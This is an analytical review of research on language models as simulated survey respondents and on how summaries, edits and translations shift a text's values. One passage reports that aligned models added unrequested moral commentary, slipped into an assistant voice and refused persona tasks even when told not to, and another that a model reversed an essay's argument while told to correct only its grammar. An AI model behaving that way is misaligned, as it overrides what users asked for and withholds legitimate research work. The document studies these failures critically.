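In their main experiment, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate social groups as each of 7,530 ANES respondents, about 30 times per respondent. ChatGPT's average rating of every group fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and it ranked the groups in much the same order. But its ratings varied too little from one simulated person to the next and were too partisan. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and the errors in such ratings often reached 10 to 20 points.

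Bisbee and colleagues show what this could do to a real study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012, and uses silicon respondents to decide how many people to interview. The number needed rises with the square of this ratio:

`spread of the answers / size of the change`

In the ANES data, the spread was 31.4 points and the change was 7.8, so a researcher would need to survey 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In ChatGPT's data, the spread was 16.1 points and the change was 12.5, so a researcher relying on it would conclude that 16 people are enough, but a survey that small would probably miss the change.

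The relationships between background and opinion in ChatGPT's data were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each characteristic, such as education or income, was related to each rating when the others were held constant. In 48% of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's data differed significantly from the human one, and in 32% of those it had the opposite sign. Argyle and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion using Cramér's V, but that test is less strict because it measures only how strongly two answers are associated, ignores the direction of the association, and doesn't control for other characteristics.

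The results varied with the wording of the prompt and the date it was run. The main prompt addressed the model in the second person ("You are a..."). When Bisbee and colleagues switched to the first person, as in the GPT-3 backstories, the model exaggerated partisanship less, but its overall error grew. They also ran one simple prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT. On average, a rating of 0 in April corresponded to about 19 in July, and a rating of 100 to about 94.

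Any method that predicts the most likely answer can be expected to lose some variety. If 60% of people with a certain background vote Republican, the best single guess for each of them is "Republican", and the simulated group becomes unanimous. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Liu and Hsu, 2026) found that conventional statistical models trained on Taiwanese survey data also produced too little variation. The problem is therefore not unique to language models, but it still matters to anyone studying how much a group disagrees.

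Evidence from other topics is mixed. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff compared 2,000 American adults with a matched synthetic sample and concluded that the synthetic sample failed on both political and non-political questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a polling company with a commercial interest in human respondents. But in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) cite a project by Hewitt and others in which GPT-4's simulated results for 476 experimental treatments had a correlation of 0.85 with the human results. A model can predict a treatment's average effect without reproducing how much respondents disagree, so this result is compatible with the failures that Bisbee and colleagues found.

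### What alignment training did to the answers

Argyle and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 with little or no alignment training, while Bisbee and colleagues used ChatGPT, an aligned model. Part of the disagreement between them may come from that difference. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had already compared the two kinds of model on American opinion. They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models, at first without describing any respondent. They scored how closely a model's answers matched those of a group:

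`score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)`

The distance is the average number of steps that answers in one set would have to move along the scale of options to match the other set. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks the fourth is three steps away and scores 0.

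| Group of Americans | GPT-3, base model | text-davinci-003, an aligned successor |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model best matched the opinions of moderates and people on low incomes, while the aligned model was closer to those of liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that the people who rated outputs for InstructGPT were mostly young and had college degrees, and almost none were over 65. This fits the shift in opinion, but we can't show that the raters caused it because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models.

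The aligned model's scores are lower in every row of the table, including the one for very liberal people. Alignment training had made the model put nearly all the probability on one option, typically more than 99%. For example, its answers showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden's performance as president. Democrats are more divided, so the model matched the most common liberal view but misrepresented liberals as a group.

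Describing a respondent helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues chose 500 contentious questions and had the models answer as members of 22 groups. They tried three ways of describing the group and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group in the prompt, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented poorly were still represented worse than the others.

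These models differed in more than their alignment training, and their makers had not fully described them. Lyman and colleagues, who include four of the original silicon-sample researchers, made a cleaner comparison by testing the base and aligned versions of six models with downloadable weights. One experiment described a person by identity and attitude toward a group, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and had the models complete that person's opinion of the group. GPT-4o then classified the 5,400 completions.

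Given the same unfinished sentence, the aligned models added moral commentary about 40% of the time, compared with 1% for the base models. In about two-thirds of cases they responded as an AI assistant instead of as the person described. When instructed not to, they still did so in about a quarter of cases, and they refused more often. About a third of the prompts specified dislike of the group. About a third of the base models' completions contained something negative about it, compared with only 9% of the aligned models' completions, even with that instruction. The two kinds of model behaved much more alike when the prompt specified a positive attitude. When asked for an opinion on cargo shorts, which have no obvious connection to anyone's identity, the aligned models did slightly better.

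Lyman and colleagues also repeated the four-word task, using the backgrounds of 1,322 respondents from the original survey. The aligned models followed the instructions more reliably, and their lists usually revealed the writer's party about as well as human lists did. But the base models' lists were too negative and the aligned models' lists too positive. Human respondents and base models both used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, while the aligned models showed almost no difference. That may be welcome in an assistant, but it makes a simulated survey less accurate. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better and that researchers should test a model on their own task first.

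### Playing a respondent or estimating a group

In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues proposed another reason for the conflicting results. A researcher can have a model answer many times as one member of a group and add up the answers, or ask it what percentage of the group would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues tried both methods on 59 Pew questions about the economy, using three models in base and aligned versions.

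The base models were better than the aligned models at answering as members of a group. Their average error was between 0.42 and 0.46 steps along the scale, while the aligned models' errors were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.70. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would give an error of 0.58, which is lower than the errors of two of the three aligned models.

Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while aligned models roughly doubled them. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, a base model would typically show a gap of about 14 points instead of 20, and an aligned model one of about 40. Aligned models also understated the disagreement within each group, so they caricatured American politics as two camps, each nearly unanimous and much further apart than real voters are.

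When asked for percentages directly, the aligned models usually did better than the base models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only in this way, did best. On average, about 14% of its predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the survey, compared with 27% if the answers were spread evenly across the options. Alignment training had made the models worse at speaking as one particular American, but it had evidently not removed the information about what different Americans think.

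Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same contrast within a single aligned model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided by race, gender and ideology into 20 groups. In 77% of the comparisons, asking the model for a group's percentages came closer to the real answers than having it simulate the group's members. The simulated members' answers varied far too little, while the direct estimates had nearly the right spread. GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included summaries of the survey, which appeared several months before the training cutoff. But both methods used the same model, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

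General alignment training seems to improve accuracy too little to justify how much it narrows the range of answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that, in one series of models tested on World Values Survey questions, this training removed about half of the spread in the answers and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Liu and Hsu found that the effect varied greatly between model families. It is unclear how the largest models would compare, because their developers do not release the base versions. Researchers who want to simulate voters with the most capable model therefore have to use one already trained as an assistant.

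## Summarising texts whose values differ from American ones

A source text already contains the values its summary should express, so the model only has to shorten the text, not infer what a certain kind of person would think. Value drift should therefore be easy to avoid. When it does occur, a reader can compare the summary with the source and see where they differ.

In 2021, when GPT-3 was still a base model, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney and six colleagues compared texts with GPT-3's summaries of them. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Pistilli et al., 2022) reported the first results, and a rewritten version with counts and more sample outputs appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026. Johnson and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 often replaced a text's values with American ones, and called this its "American accent". *Measuring the Machine*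 (Johnson, 2026) describes the accent as the model's "normative centre of gravity". The outputs clearly show that GPT-3 could reverse a text's values, but they are weaker evidence that it moved them towards American ones.

### How the test worked

The seven researchers had between them lived in or held citizenship of ten countries, and they spoke six languages. Each chose texts, including laws, political speeches and philosophy, from cultures they knew firsthand. The texts had to be public and express a clear value. These values were often less common in the United States, according to sources such as the World Values Survey.

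The team used two templates from OpenAI. One puts "tl;dr:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after the text, as internet users do before a short summary. The other presents the text as something a second-grader, a child of about seven, has asked about, for the model to explain in simple words. Base GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, so both templates let it summarise by continuing a document.

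All the tests ran on Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, with outputs of at most 250 tokens. The 2026 paper reports a temperature of 0.3 for its main cases, while the team's 2022 version reported an average of about 0.5 and larger penalties for repeating words. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. The 2022 version also reports three to five runs per test, whereas the 2026 paper reports six for each English text (three with each template) and usually ten to twelve for texts in other languages.

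The researchers then read the outputs together, set aside incoherent ones and discussed whether the values had changed. Because they judged as a group, nobody knows how often they would have disagreed judging alone. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-3 during the months of testing without documenting the changes, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

### A summary of Australia's gun law, line by line

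In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within months Australia banned automatic and semi-automatic weapons, bought back nearly 700,000 guns and tightened its licensing rules. The team gave GPT-3 a section of the law that makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. Of the six summaries, four kept this value reasonably well, one reversed it, and one blamed the Greens, a political party.

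| GPT-3's summary | The law |
|---|---|
| The government "wants to ban" all automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Prohibits automatic and self-loading rifles and shotguns "except in special circumstances" |
| Anyone who wants a gun will have to prove a "genuine reason" | Requires licence holders to prove a genuine reason |
| This is the first step towards confiscating all firearms | Offers compensation and an amnesty to people who surrender certain prohibited firearms |
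| It will end "the right to self-defense" | Mentions no such right and makes possession a privilege |
| Australians should tell their representatives to "vote against this bill" | Contains no appeal to readers, and had been agreed 25 years earlier |

The first two lines of the summary are accurate, except that they leave out the exception. The model invented the rest. The main text of the 2026 paper prints a shorter extract of the prompt, which ends before the rules on rifles and genuine reasons, so more of the summary looks invented than actually was. The longer prompt printed in 2022 includes both.

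The change comes between one sentence and the next. Once the model had written that the government "wants to ban" guns, the text looked more like the work of an opponent of gun control, and the model continued it as such a person would. This reading goes beyond what the researchers claim, but it would explain why the paragraph begins as an accurate summary and ends by campaigning against gun control.

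Johnson and colleagues cite the World Values Survey as evidence that the reversal was American. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 69.5% of Americans chose freedom, compared with 51.2% of Australians. In the United States, 28.3% had carried a knife, gun or other weapon for their security, compared with 4.7% in Australia. Most Australians also chose freedom, though, and the researchers acknowledge that these questions don't quite match the law. They also cite a 2019 poll that asked Americans directly about guns. Overall, 47% put the right to own guns ahead of controlling them, but the figure was 81% among Republicans and 21% among Democrats. The sixth summary is therefore closer to the Republican view than to that of Americans in general.

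### Gender, refugees and secularism

Other texts fared much worse than the gun law. These are the counts that the 2026 paper gives:

| Source text | Runs | Summaries that kept its values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian gun law | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees | 20 | 6 |
| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 |

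In the passage from *The Second Sex* (1949), the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists him intelligently and then lets him persuade her. One of GPT-3's summaries turned this into dating advice, in which women find nice men boring and prefer dangerous ones. Another stated that Western men want equals and Western women want superiors, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. An output in French copied the passage word for word and added that it was "a call to rape".

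The team had to make the second-grader a boy or a girl because French grammar requires a gender. GPT-3 copied the passage both times, but in the version with a boy it added a negation, so the ideal woman no longer submits freely.

The dating advice resembles a familiar American genre. The accusation of rape is harder to identify as American, because it condemns the male fantasy, as de Beauvoir did, but mistakes her for its defender. Johnson and colleagues connect it with a poll in which 25% of Americans, but only 8% of French people, agreed that women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. But someone who doubts such claims would be unlikely to see a call to rape in a passage that doesn't mention it. The passage is also ironic, so a person who read it without the rest of the book could easily make the same mistake.

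In 2015 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, defended the admission of refugees in the speech remembered for "Wir schaffen das" ("We can do it"). The researchers' excerpt describes the exhaustion and fear of people fleeing Eritrea, Syria and northern Iraq, and bases the principles for dealing with them on the German constitution. The outputs varied so much that the researchers ran the excerpt through the model 20 times. They classed 6 outputs as faithful, 10 as showing drift and 5 as nonsensical or irrelevant. These add up to 21, so either one output belongs to two categories or a count is wrong.

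In one output the speaker favours limiting immigration, first without giving a reason, then for humanitarian reasons and then for economic ones. According to another, Germans should treat refugees well so that they don't become dangerous. Johnson and colleagues see in these outputs American rhetoric about scarcity and security, especially that of the first Trump administration. But these outputs were in German, and many politicians in Germany were also demanding limits on immigration. A third output distinguishes asylum from refugee protection, as German law does, which suggests that the model drew on German sources.

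The team's account of the source is also questionable. It described the excerpt's value as a duty of wealthy countries to take in refugees. The speech may express that value, but in the printed excerpt Merkel asks only for clear principles based on the constitution. She also says that most Germans fortunately do not know such exhaustion. The English translation printed in 2022 omits the "not", as does the main text of the 2026 paper, although the paper's appendix has the right wording. If GPT-3 received the faulty version, the translators had already changed the meaning before the model summarised it.

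The survey figures on immigration are also not directly comparable. The paper compares the 32% of Americans who thought immigration increases unemployment with the 49.9% of Germans who disagreed. Without the share of Germans who agreed, readers cannot tell from these figures how far apart the countries are.

GPT-3's summaries drifted most from the source on French secularism. The source was an excerpt from a 2003 report by the Stasi Commission, an official inquiry. The report presents secularism as a value that unites the nation and protects individual freedom. In one English output, GPT-3 wrote that France is not a democracy and that the government fears Islamism will lead to civil war; in a French one, it wrote that Muslims want to take away the country's values. The excerpt doesn't mention Islam. GPT-3's stereotype of Muslims, which Abid and colleagues documented, probably contributed.

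Johnson and colleagues trace these outputs to American fears after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and to American ideas about religious freedom. An American might well call French secularism undemocratic, but fear of Muslims is a theme of French politics too. The two complaints also conflict, since the first is against restrictions on religion and the second is in favor of more. In 2022 the researchers described the source's value as a ban on religious symbols in public, but in 2026 they described it as national unity and individual freedom, so a summary could be faithful to one description and not the other.

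Some cases are reported without counts. In one, the text was a 2021 speech by the Lithuanian president, Gitanas Nausėda, about people the Soviet Union had deported. GPT-3 responded in garbled Lithuanian, at one point describing deportation as a legal right of the Lithuanian people. The model had evidently learned too little Lithuanian to summarise anything, so the output reveals little about its values.

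The 2022 version contains three more texts. One is a Spanish minister's speech that linked feminism with gay and transgender rights. GPT-3 produced text that denied the link and attacked her government for cutting social rights and the budget for fighting violence against women. That complaint sounds more like an argument within Spain than an American one. Another is the Philippine constitution's article on marriage, which the country's laws treat as permanent. The outputs focused on marriage being between a man and a woman. The third is a Colombian Indigenous manifesto, which the model mostly repeated.

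### How American the drift was

Blaming the drift on American training text requires a comparison with American texts, and the 2022 version includes two. GPT-3's summaries kept the values of a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement against sexual violence. In every run, they lost the values of "The Ballot or the Bullet", a 1964 speech by the Black activist Malcolm X. He accused politicians of taking Black people's votes and giving them nothing in return. GPT-3's output instead repeated the claim that the Democrats were the party of slavery and the Ku Klux Klan, a line from present-day party politics.

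Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that drift was often less pronounced when the author was American. With one success and one complete failure, readers can't check this. Malcolm X is not a fair control either, because he was attacking mainstream American politics. A better one would be a speech in praise of individual freedom. If GPT-3 turned one in six summaries of that speech into a plea for tighter government control, then the Australian result would show only that the model was unreliable. The comparison needed is:

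`accent = P(drift towards US values | foreign text) − P(drift away from US values | US text)`

If GPT-3 made mistakes in all directions, the two probabilities would be about equal. A large positive difference would be evidence of an accent. The published counts provide only part of the first probability, because they show how often values changed but not how often they changed in an American direction.

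The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. One reversal in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, using a 95% confidence interval. The team's appendix presents a text as a case of drift if its value changed in at least one of six English runs, or one of three in another language. If the chance of a change in any one run is q, the chance that a text meets the English threshold is:

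`1 − (1 − q)^6`

This comes to 26% for q = 5% and 47% for q = 10%, so a model that rarely altered values would still produce many cases. This can't explain the results for French secularism, where 11 of 12 summaries failed, but the doubt there is about which way the summaries drifted, not how often.

It is also unclear which Americans' values the accent reflects. Johnson and colleagues define it as a preference for autonomy, individual rights, markets and a libertarian morality. The gun summary fits this definition, but the outputs about closing the border and treating Muslims as a threat do not, because both positions call for more state power. These outputs share the tone of angry political commentary, which people write in many countries.

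### Continuing a text instead of summarising it

The "TL;DR" template may have encouraged that tone. People on forums such as Reddit use the abbreviation before a blunt summary, which often includes their own verdict. A base model prompted with it is therefore more likely to write like a forum commenter, and forum comments on gun control are more likely to sound angry than entries in a legal encyclopedia. The team ran both templates but didn't report their results separately, so this remains a guess.

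The effect of the second-grader template is easier to see in the outputs. One German output first says that refugees have often been through terrible things and that Germans should help them. After a closing quotation mark, a narrator continues, "I then went on to explain to him", and adds that Germany cannot take in everyone and must decide who comes. "Him" is presumably the child. GPT-3 had finished a faithful summary and started writing a story about the adult who gave it. The sentence "I'm a big fan of plain language" also appears in the middle of a summary of a UNESCO text.

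OpenAI researchers saw similar behaviour with a text that contained no contested values. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison gave base GPT-3 a four-sentence story about a woman who sells a goat at the market for five dollars. The model summarised it correctly, then added a complaint that the author had left out important details. The researchers chose this example by hand from ten outputs, so it shows that GPT-3 could add such commentary but not how often it did.

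Whether the model misread the source or added an opinion afterwards makes little difference to someone relying on the summary, but it matters a good deal for explaining the model's American accent. If the model had understood the source and then continued in a different speaker's voice, a better prompt template might have removed much of the drift towards American values without any change to the training data.

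### The case for studying rare outputs

Johnson and colleagues expected critics to accuse them of cherry-picking. They prefer to call their method beachcombing, after the practice of collecting interesting objects that wash up on a shore. They think an unusual output can reveal a tendency that averages hide. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who treated odd cases as possible signs of an underlying mechanism, and Bent Flyvbjerg's defence of the case study in social science. They also point out that rare failures add up when millions of people use a model. If one summary in a thousand reversed the meaning of a law, a service producing ten million summaries a day would publish 10,000 reversals.

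This is a good argument for looking for examples, as people do when they test software for dangerous faults, but collecting examples can't establish which way the values drift. A researcher who collects outputs because they seem American will end up with a collection that seems American, whatever the model usually writes. The paper describes its examples as illustrative and not statistically representative, yet its abstract claims that values shift along "predictable cultural axes". Predicting the shifts would require counting how often they occur in each direction, which this method doesn't do.

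### Texts written by many nations

The researchers report that documents drafted by many countries kept their values when summarised. Their main example is the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, which gives women and men the same right to decide how many children to have and when. The United States is one of six UN members that have not ratified it. In 2026 the team reported that seven of eight summaries preserved this value very well.

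Of the eight outputs printed in the paper, six restate the right in simple language. Another reads "The right to an abortion is a human right", which goes beyond the excerpt, which doesn't mention abortion. The last calls the UN's opinions about how to treat women "all bad". A stricter reader would therefore count six. In 2022, the team had listed this convention among the texts whose values changed, and described the outputs as leaning towards "pro-life" views. None of the eight outputs printed in 2026 leans that way, and the later paper does not explain the contradiction.

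The other example comes from a draft of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The excerpt requires everyone who develops or uses AI to obey environmental law and reduce the technology's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. Most of the seven published summaries praise AI as a tool for conservation or for fighting climate change, an idea the excerpt doesn't contain. Three mention AI's energy use, but none mentions the duty to obey the law. The researchers called it drift when GPT-3 turned Merkel's constitutional duty into a matter of discretion, and by that standard several of the UNESCO summaries drifted too.

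Johnson and colleagues offer two explanations for the stability they saw. The first is that no single culture's outlook dominates a document written by authors from many cultures, which would make its values harder to displace. The second is that diplomats choose neutral, rights-based wording that everyone can accept. Such wording contains little for a model to contradict, and the model may treat the values as settled facts.

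The second explanation fits better with how a base model works, because it concerns the words in the prompt, whereas GPT-3 had no direct information about how many countries had negotiated a text. A simpler possibility for the women's convention is that GPT-3 saw good summaries of this clause during training, since many websites quote and paraphrase the convention.

The stability may be partly due to chance, because there were few runs. The summaries preserved the Australian gun law's values in four of six runs and the convention's in seven of eight. If both texts were equally easy to summarise, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time.

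### Changing GPT-3's values with eighty examples

While Johnson's team was testing GPT-3, OpenAI was trying to change the model's default values. Solaiman and Dennison published their method, PALMS, in June 2021. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, injustice and relationships, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly. Finally, they trained GPT-3 further on the 80 pairs, a process called fine-tuning.

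As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to separate the effect of the chosen values from that of well-written text in general. They put 40 new questions to each model, and three people scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The largest model's average score rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics and behaviour. The control improved less. Larger models changed more than smaller ones. On most tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, the largest model scored within one percentage point of its earlier result. The model had not just memorised the answers, since 34 of the 40 questions had no close counterpart among the 80 training examples.

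When asked who the most beautiful person is, base GPT-3 described an old man with children and grandchildren, "healthy, wealthy and wise" at the end of his life. After fine-tuning, the model answered that it depends on whom you ask, and that some people care more about inner beauty. The second answer expresses the position that OpenAI's researchers had written down in advance, which is that beauty is subjective. Many cultures have firmer ideas about beauty, so this position is less neutral than it sounds.

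Solaiman and Dennison say they based their positions on American law and international human rights law because this was the lens they "felt able to model". They suggest that other groups could write datasets for their own cultures, but warn that any position chosen for a large group may marginalise minorities within it.

Of the people who scored the answers, 74% were white and 77% were between 25 and 44 years old. Solaiman and Dennison give no figures for citizenship. The claim mentioned earlier that 74% were US citizens comes from Johnson and colleagues' 2026 paper, which also lists 77% as white and seems to have mixed up the categories. The team's 2022 version has the correct figures. The raters had less influence on the model's values than readers might infer from these figures, because they checked the answers against positions that two OpenAI researchers had already chosen.

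### Value drift in newer models

Tests of newer models use mostly American news, debate topics and English social media posts. They can show whether summaries still change a text's values, but not whether summaries of foreign texts shift towards American values. In news summaries, values now shift mainly towards the middle.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It used 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarised every article, producing 41,331 summaries. On average, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be verified from it.

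The browsers gave about 31% of the politically slanted articles a more neutral summary, but gave only 2.6% of the neutral ones a slanted summary. They weakened the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. They toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suspect that this reflects how writers express the two attitudes rather than a bias against Republicans, although their evidence is a reading of selected examples.

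Smaller studies found a shift in the same direction. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine models and found that their news summaries converged towards centrist wording, with Grok 4's the most likely to take a side. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) describes a shift towards a neutral tone in summaries that keep most of the facts. But *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) reports that models can also add a slant that a human summary of the same article lacks, even on science and public health.

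Readers may want a neutral summary of a partisan article, but the summary still shows value drift if the source ranked one good above another and the summary doesn't. Suppose a current model wrote that Australia's gun law "balances public safety with the interests of gun owners". The law puts safety first, so the summary would have removed that ranking, as GPT-3 did, though in more neutral language.

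Models also change the meaning of people's writing when they edit it. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

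The same researchers avoided this problem by having three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

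When a model has to argue for an opinion, the drift can go the other way, towards the extremes. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave models a position on each of 112 debate topics, such as raising the fuel tax, and had them write a short argument for it. A second copy of the model then read the argument and judged the writer's position on a five-point scale. Their measure is the share of positions that survived both steps, averaged over the five possible starting points. Guessing would give 20%, and none of the nine models exceeded 70%. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

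| Position given to the model | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The average was 59%. Most mild opinions became strong ones, partly because the test is strict. A paragraph arguing for a fuel tax is likely to sound committed, and human writers might not convey the difference between "agree" and "agree strongly" much better. More seriously, GPT-5.4 sometimes turned agreement into disagreement on the proposition that people should abandon the use of AI. Having it check its work and reason for longer raised the average to 77.5%.

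Translation gives the most encouraging result. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. People had already labelled the posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A program detected these concerns almost as well in Polish as in English, which suggests that the translations preserved them. The gap was 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude checked a sample of the translations, with some human validation, and found serious errors in 1.5% of them, including reversed meanings. Slang, swearing and culturally specific phrases caused the most trouble.

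The labels record which moral concern a post raises, but not which side it takes. "Respect your elders" and "defy your elders" both belong under authority, so a translation that turned one into the other could still pass the main test. Skórski translated out of English, the language that dominates the training data, whereas the texts that GPT-3 distorted most often went from other languages into English.

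## Answering value surveys as people of other countries

A model answering a survey question, such as whether abortion can ever be justified, has no source text to follow, as it would when summarising a speech. If the prompt names no country, the answer reflects the model's default values. If it names one, the answer depends on what the model has learned about the people there, and researchers can compare it with that country's responses to the World Values Survey.

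### From ten answers to a point on a map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured how much GPT models' answers differ from those of people in 107 countries and territories. The final version (2024) covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. It uses Inglehart and Welzel's map of national values. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular values, which go with more acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

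Ten survey items determine a country's position. Eight cover how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and how proud they are of their nationality. The other two are short indexes of people's political priorities and of the qualities they think children should learn.

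A statistical method called principal component analysis turns the ten answers into two scores. It looks for weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. Tao and colleagues applied it to 393,536 responses collected between 2005 and 2022. Each score has the form:

`score = Σ weight × (answer − human average) / human spread`

One set of weights gives the horizontal position and another the vertical one, after a final rescaling to match the published map. A country's point is the average of its people's points. To place a model, the researchers put its ten answers through the same formula. The cultural distance between a model and a country is then the length of the straight line between their points:

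`d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)`

In an invented example, a model lies at (2.5, 0.8) and a country at (−0.7, −1.6). The distance between them is √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4.0. If the model moves to (−0.4, −1.2) when told to answer as someone from that country, the distance falls to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

The two scores account for only 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so two countries can be close together on the map and still differ in their answers to several questions.

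### Five GPT models with and without a country

To find each model's default position, Tao and colleagues told it to answer as "an average human being". They repeated this with nine similar descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try another. The version they used, text-davinci-002, had some training to follow instructions, so it was not the 2020 base model.

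By default, all five models' answers leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o's were closest to those of Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from those of Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. The models differed more on the vertical axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. The results also suggest a factual mistake, since the prompt asked for an average human being and far more people live in India or China than in all the countries near GPT-4o's point combined.

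The researchers then tried country prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a particular country. Their prompt described someone born and living there.

| | Average distance by default | Average distance with the country named | Share of countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
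| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

When asked to answer as people of a particular country, GPT-3 gave answers slightly closer to that country's actual survey responses in most cases. For the three newest models, doing this cut the average distance between the models' answers and the actual responses by over a third. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

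When GPT-4o was prompted to answer as a person from Finland, the distance between its answers and the country's real ones rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Andorra, Switzerland and Luxembourg, which had also been close to GPT-4o's default position, ended up more than two units away. The prompt could hardly have improved the match for countries this close, but that doesn't explain why it made the match so much worse. For Finland, it must have moved GPT-4o's answers at least 2.23 units from the default. Naming a country apparently changed the model's answers even when they were already right. Taiwan differed in that its distance was already 2.40 without the prompt, and it rose to 3.94.

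### Similarity to the model falls with distance from the United States

The map compresses the answers to ten questions into two numbers, while *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, used 262 variables from the survey. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least like those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

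For each country, Atari and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's answers and the national averages. They then compared these similarity scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the countries. Countries culturally further from the United States tended to be less similar to the model (a correlation of −0.70). Similarity was even more strongly correlated with national income and with the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each). The model could therefore reflect the outlook of rich countries in general as much as that of the United States in particular.

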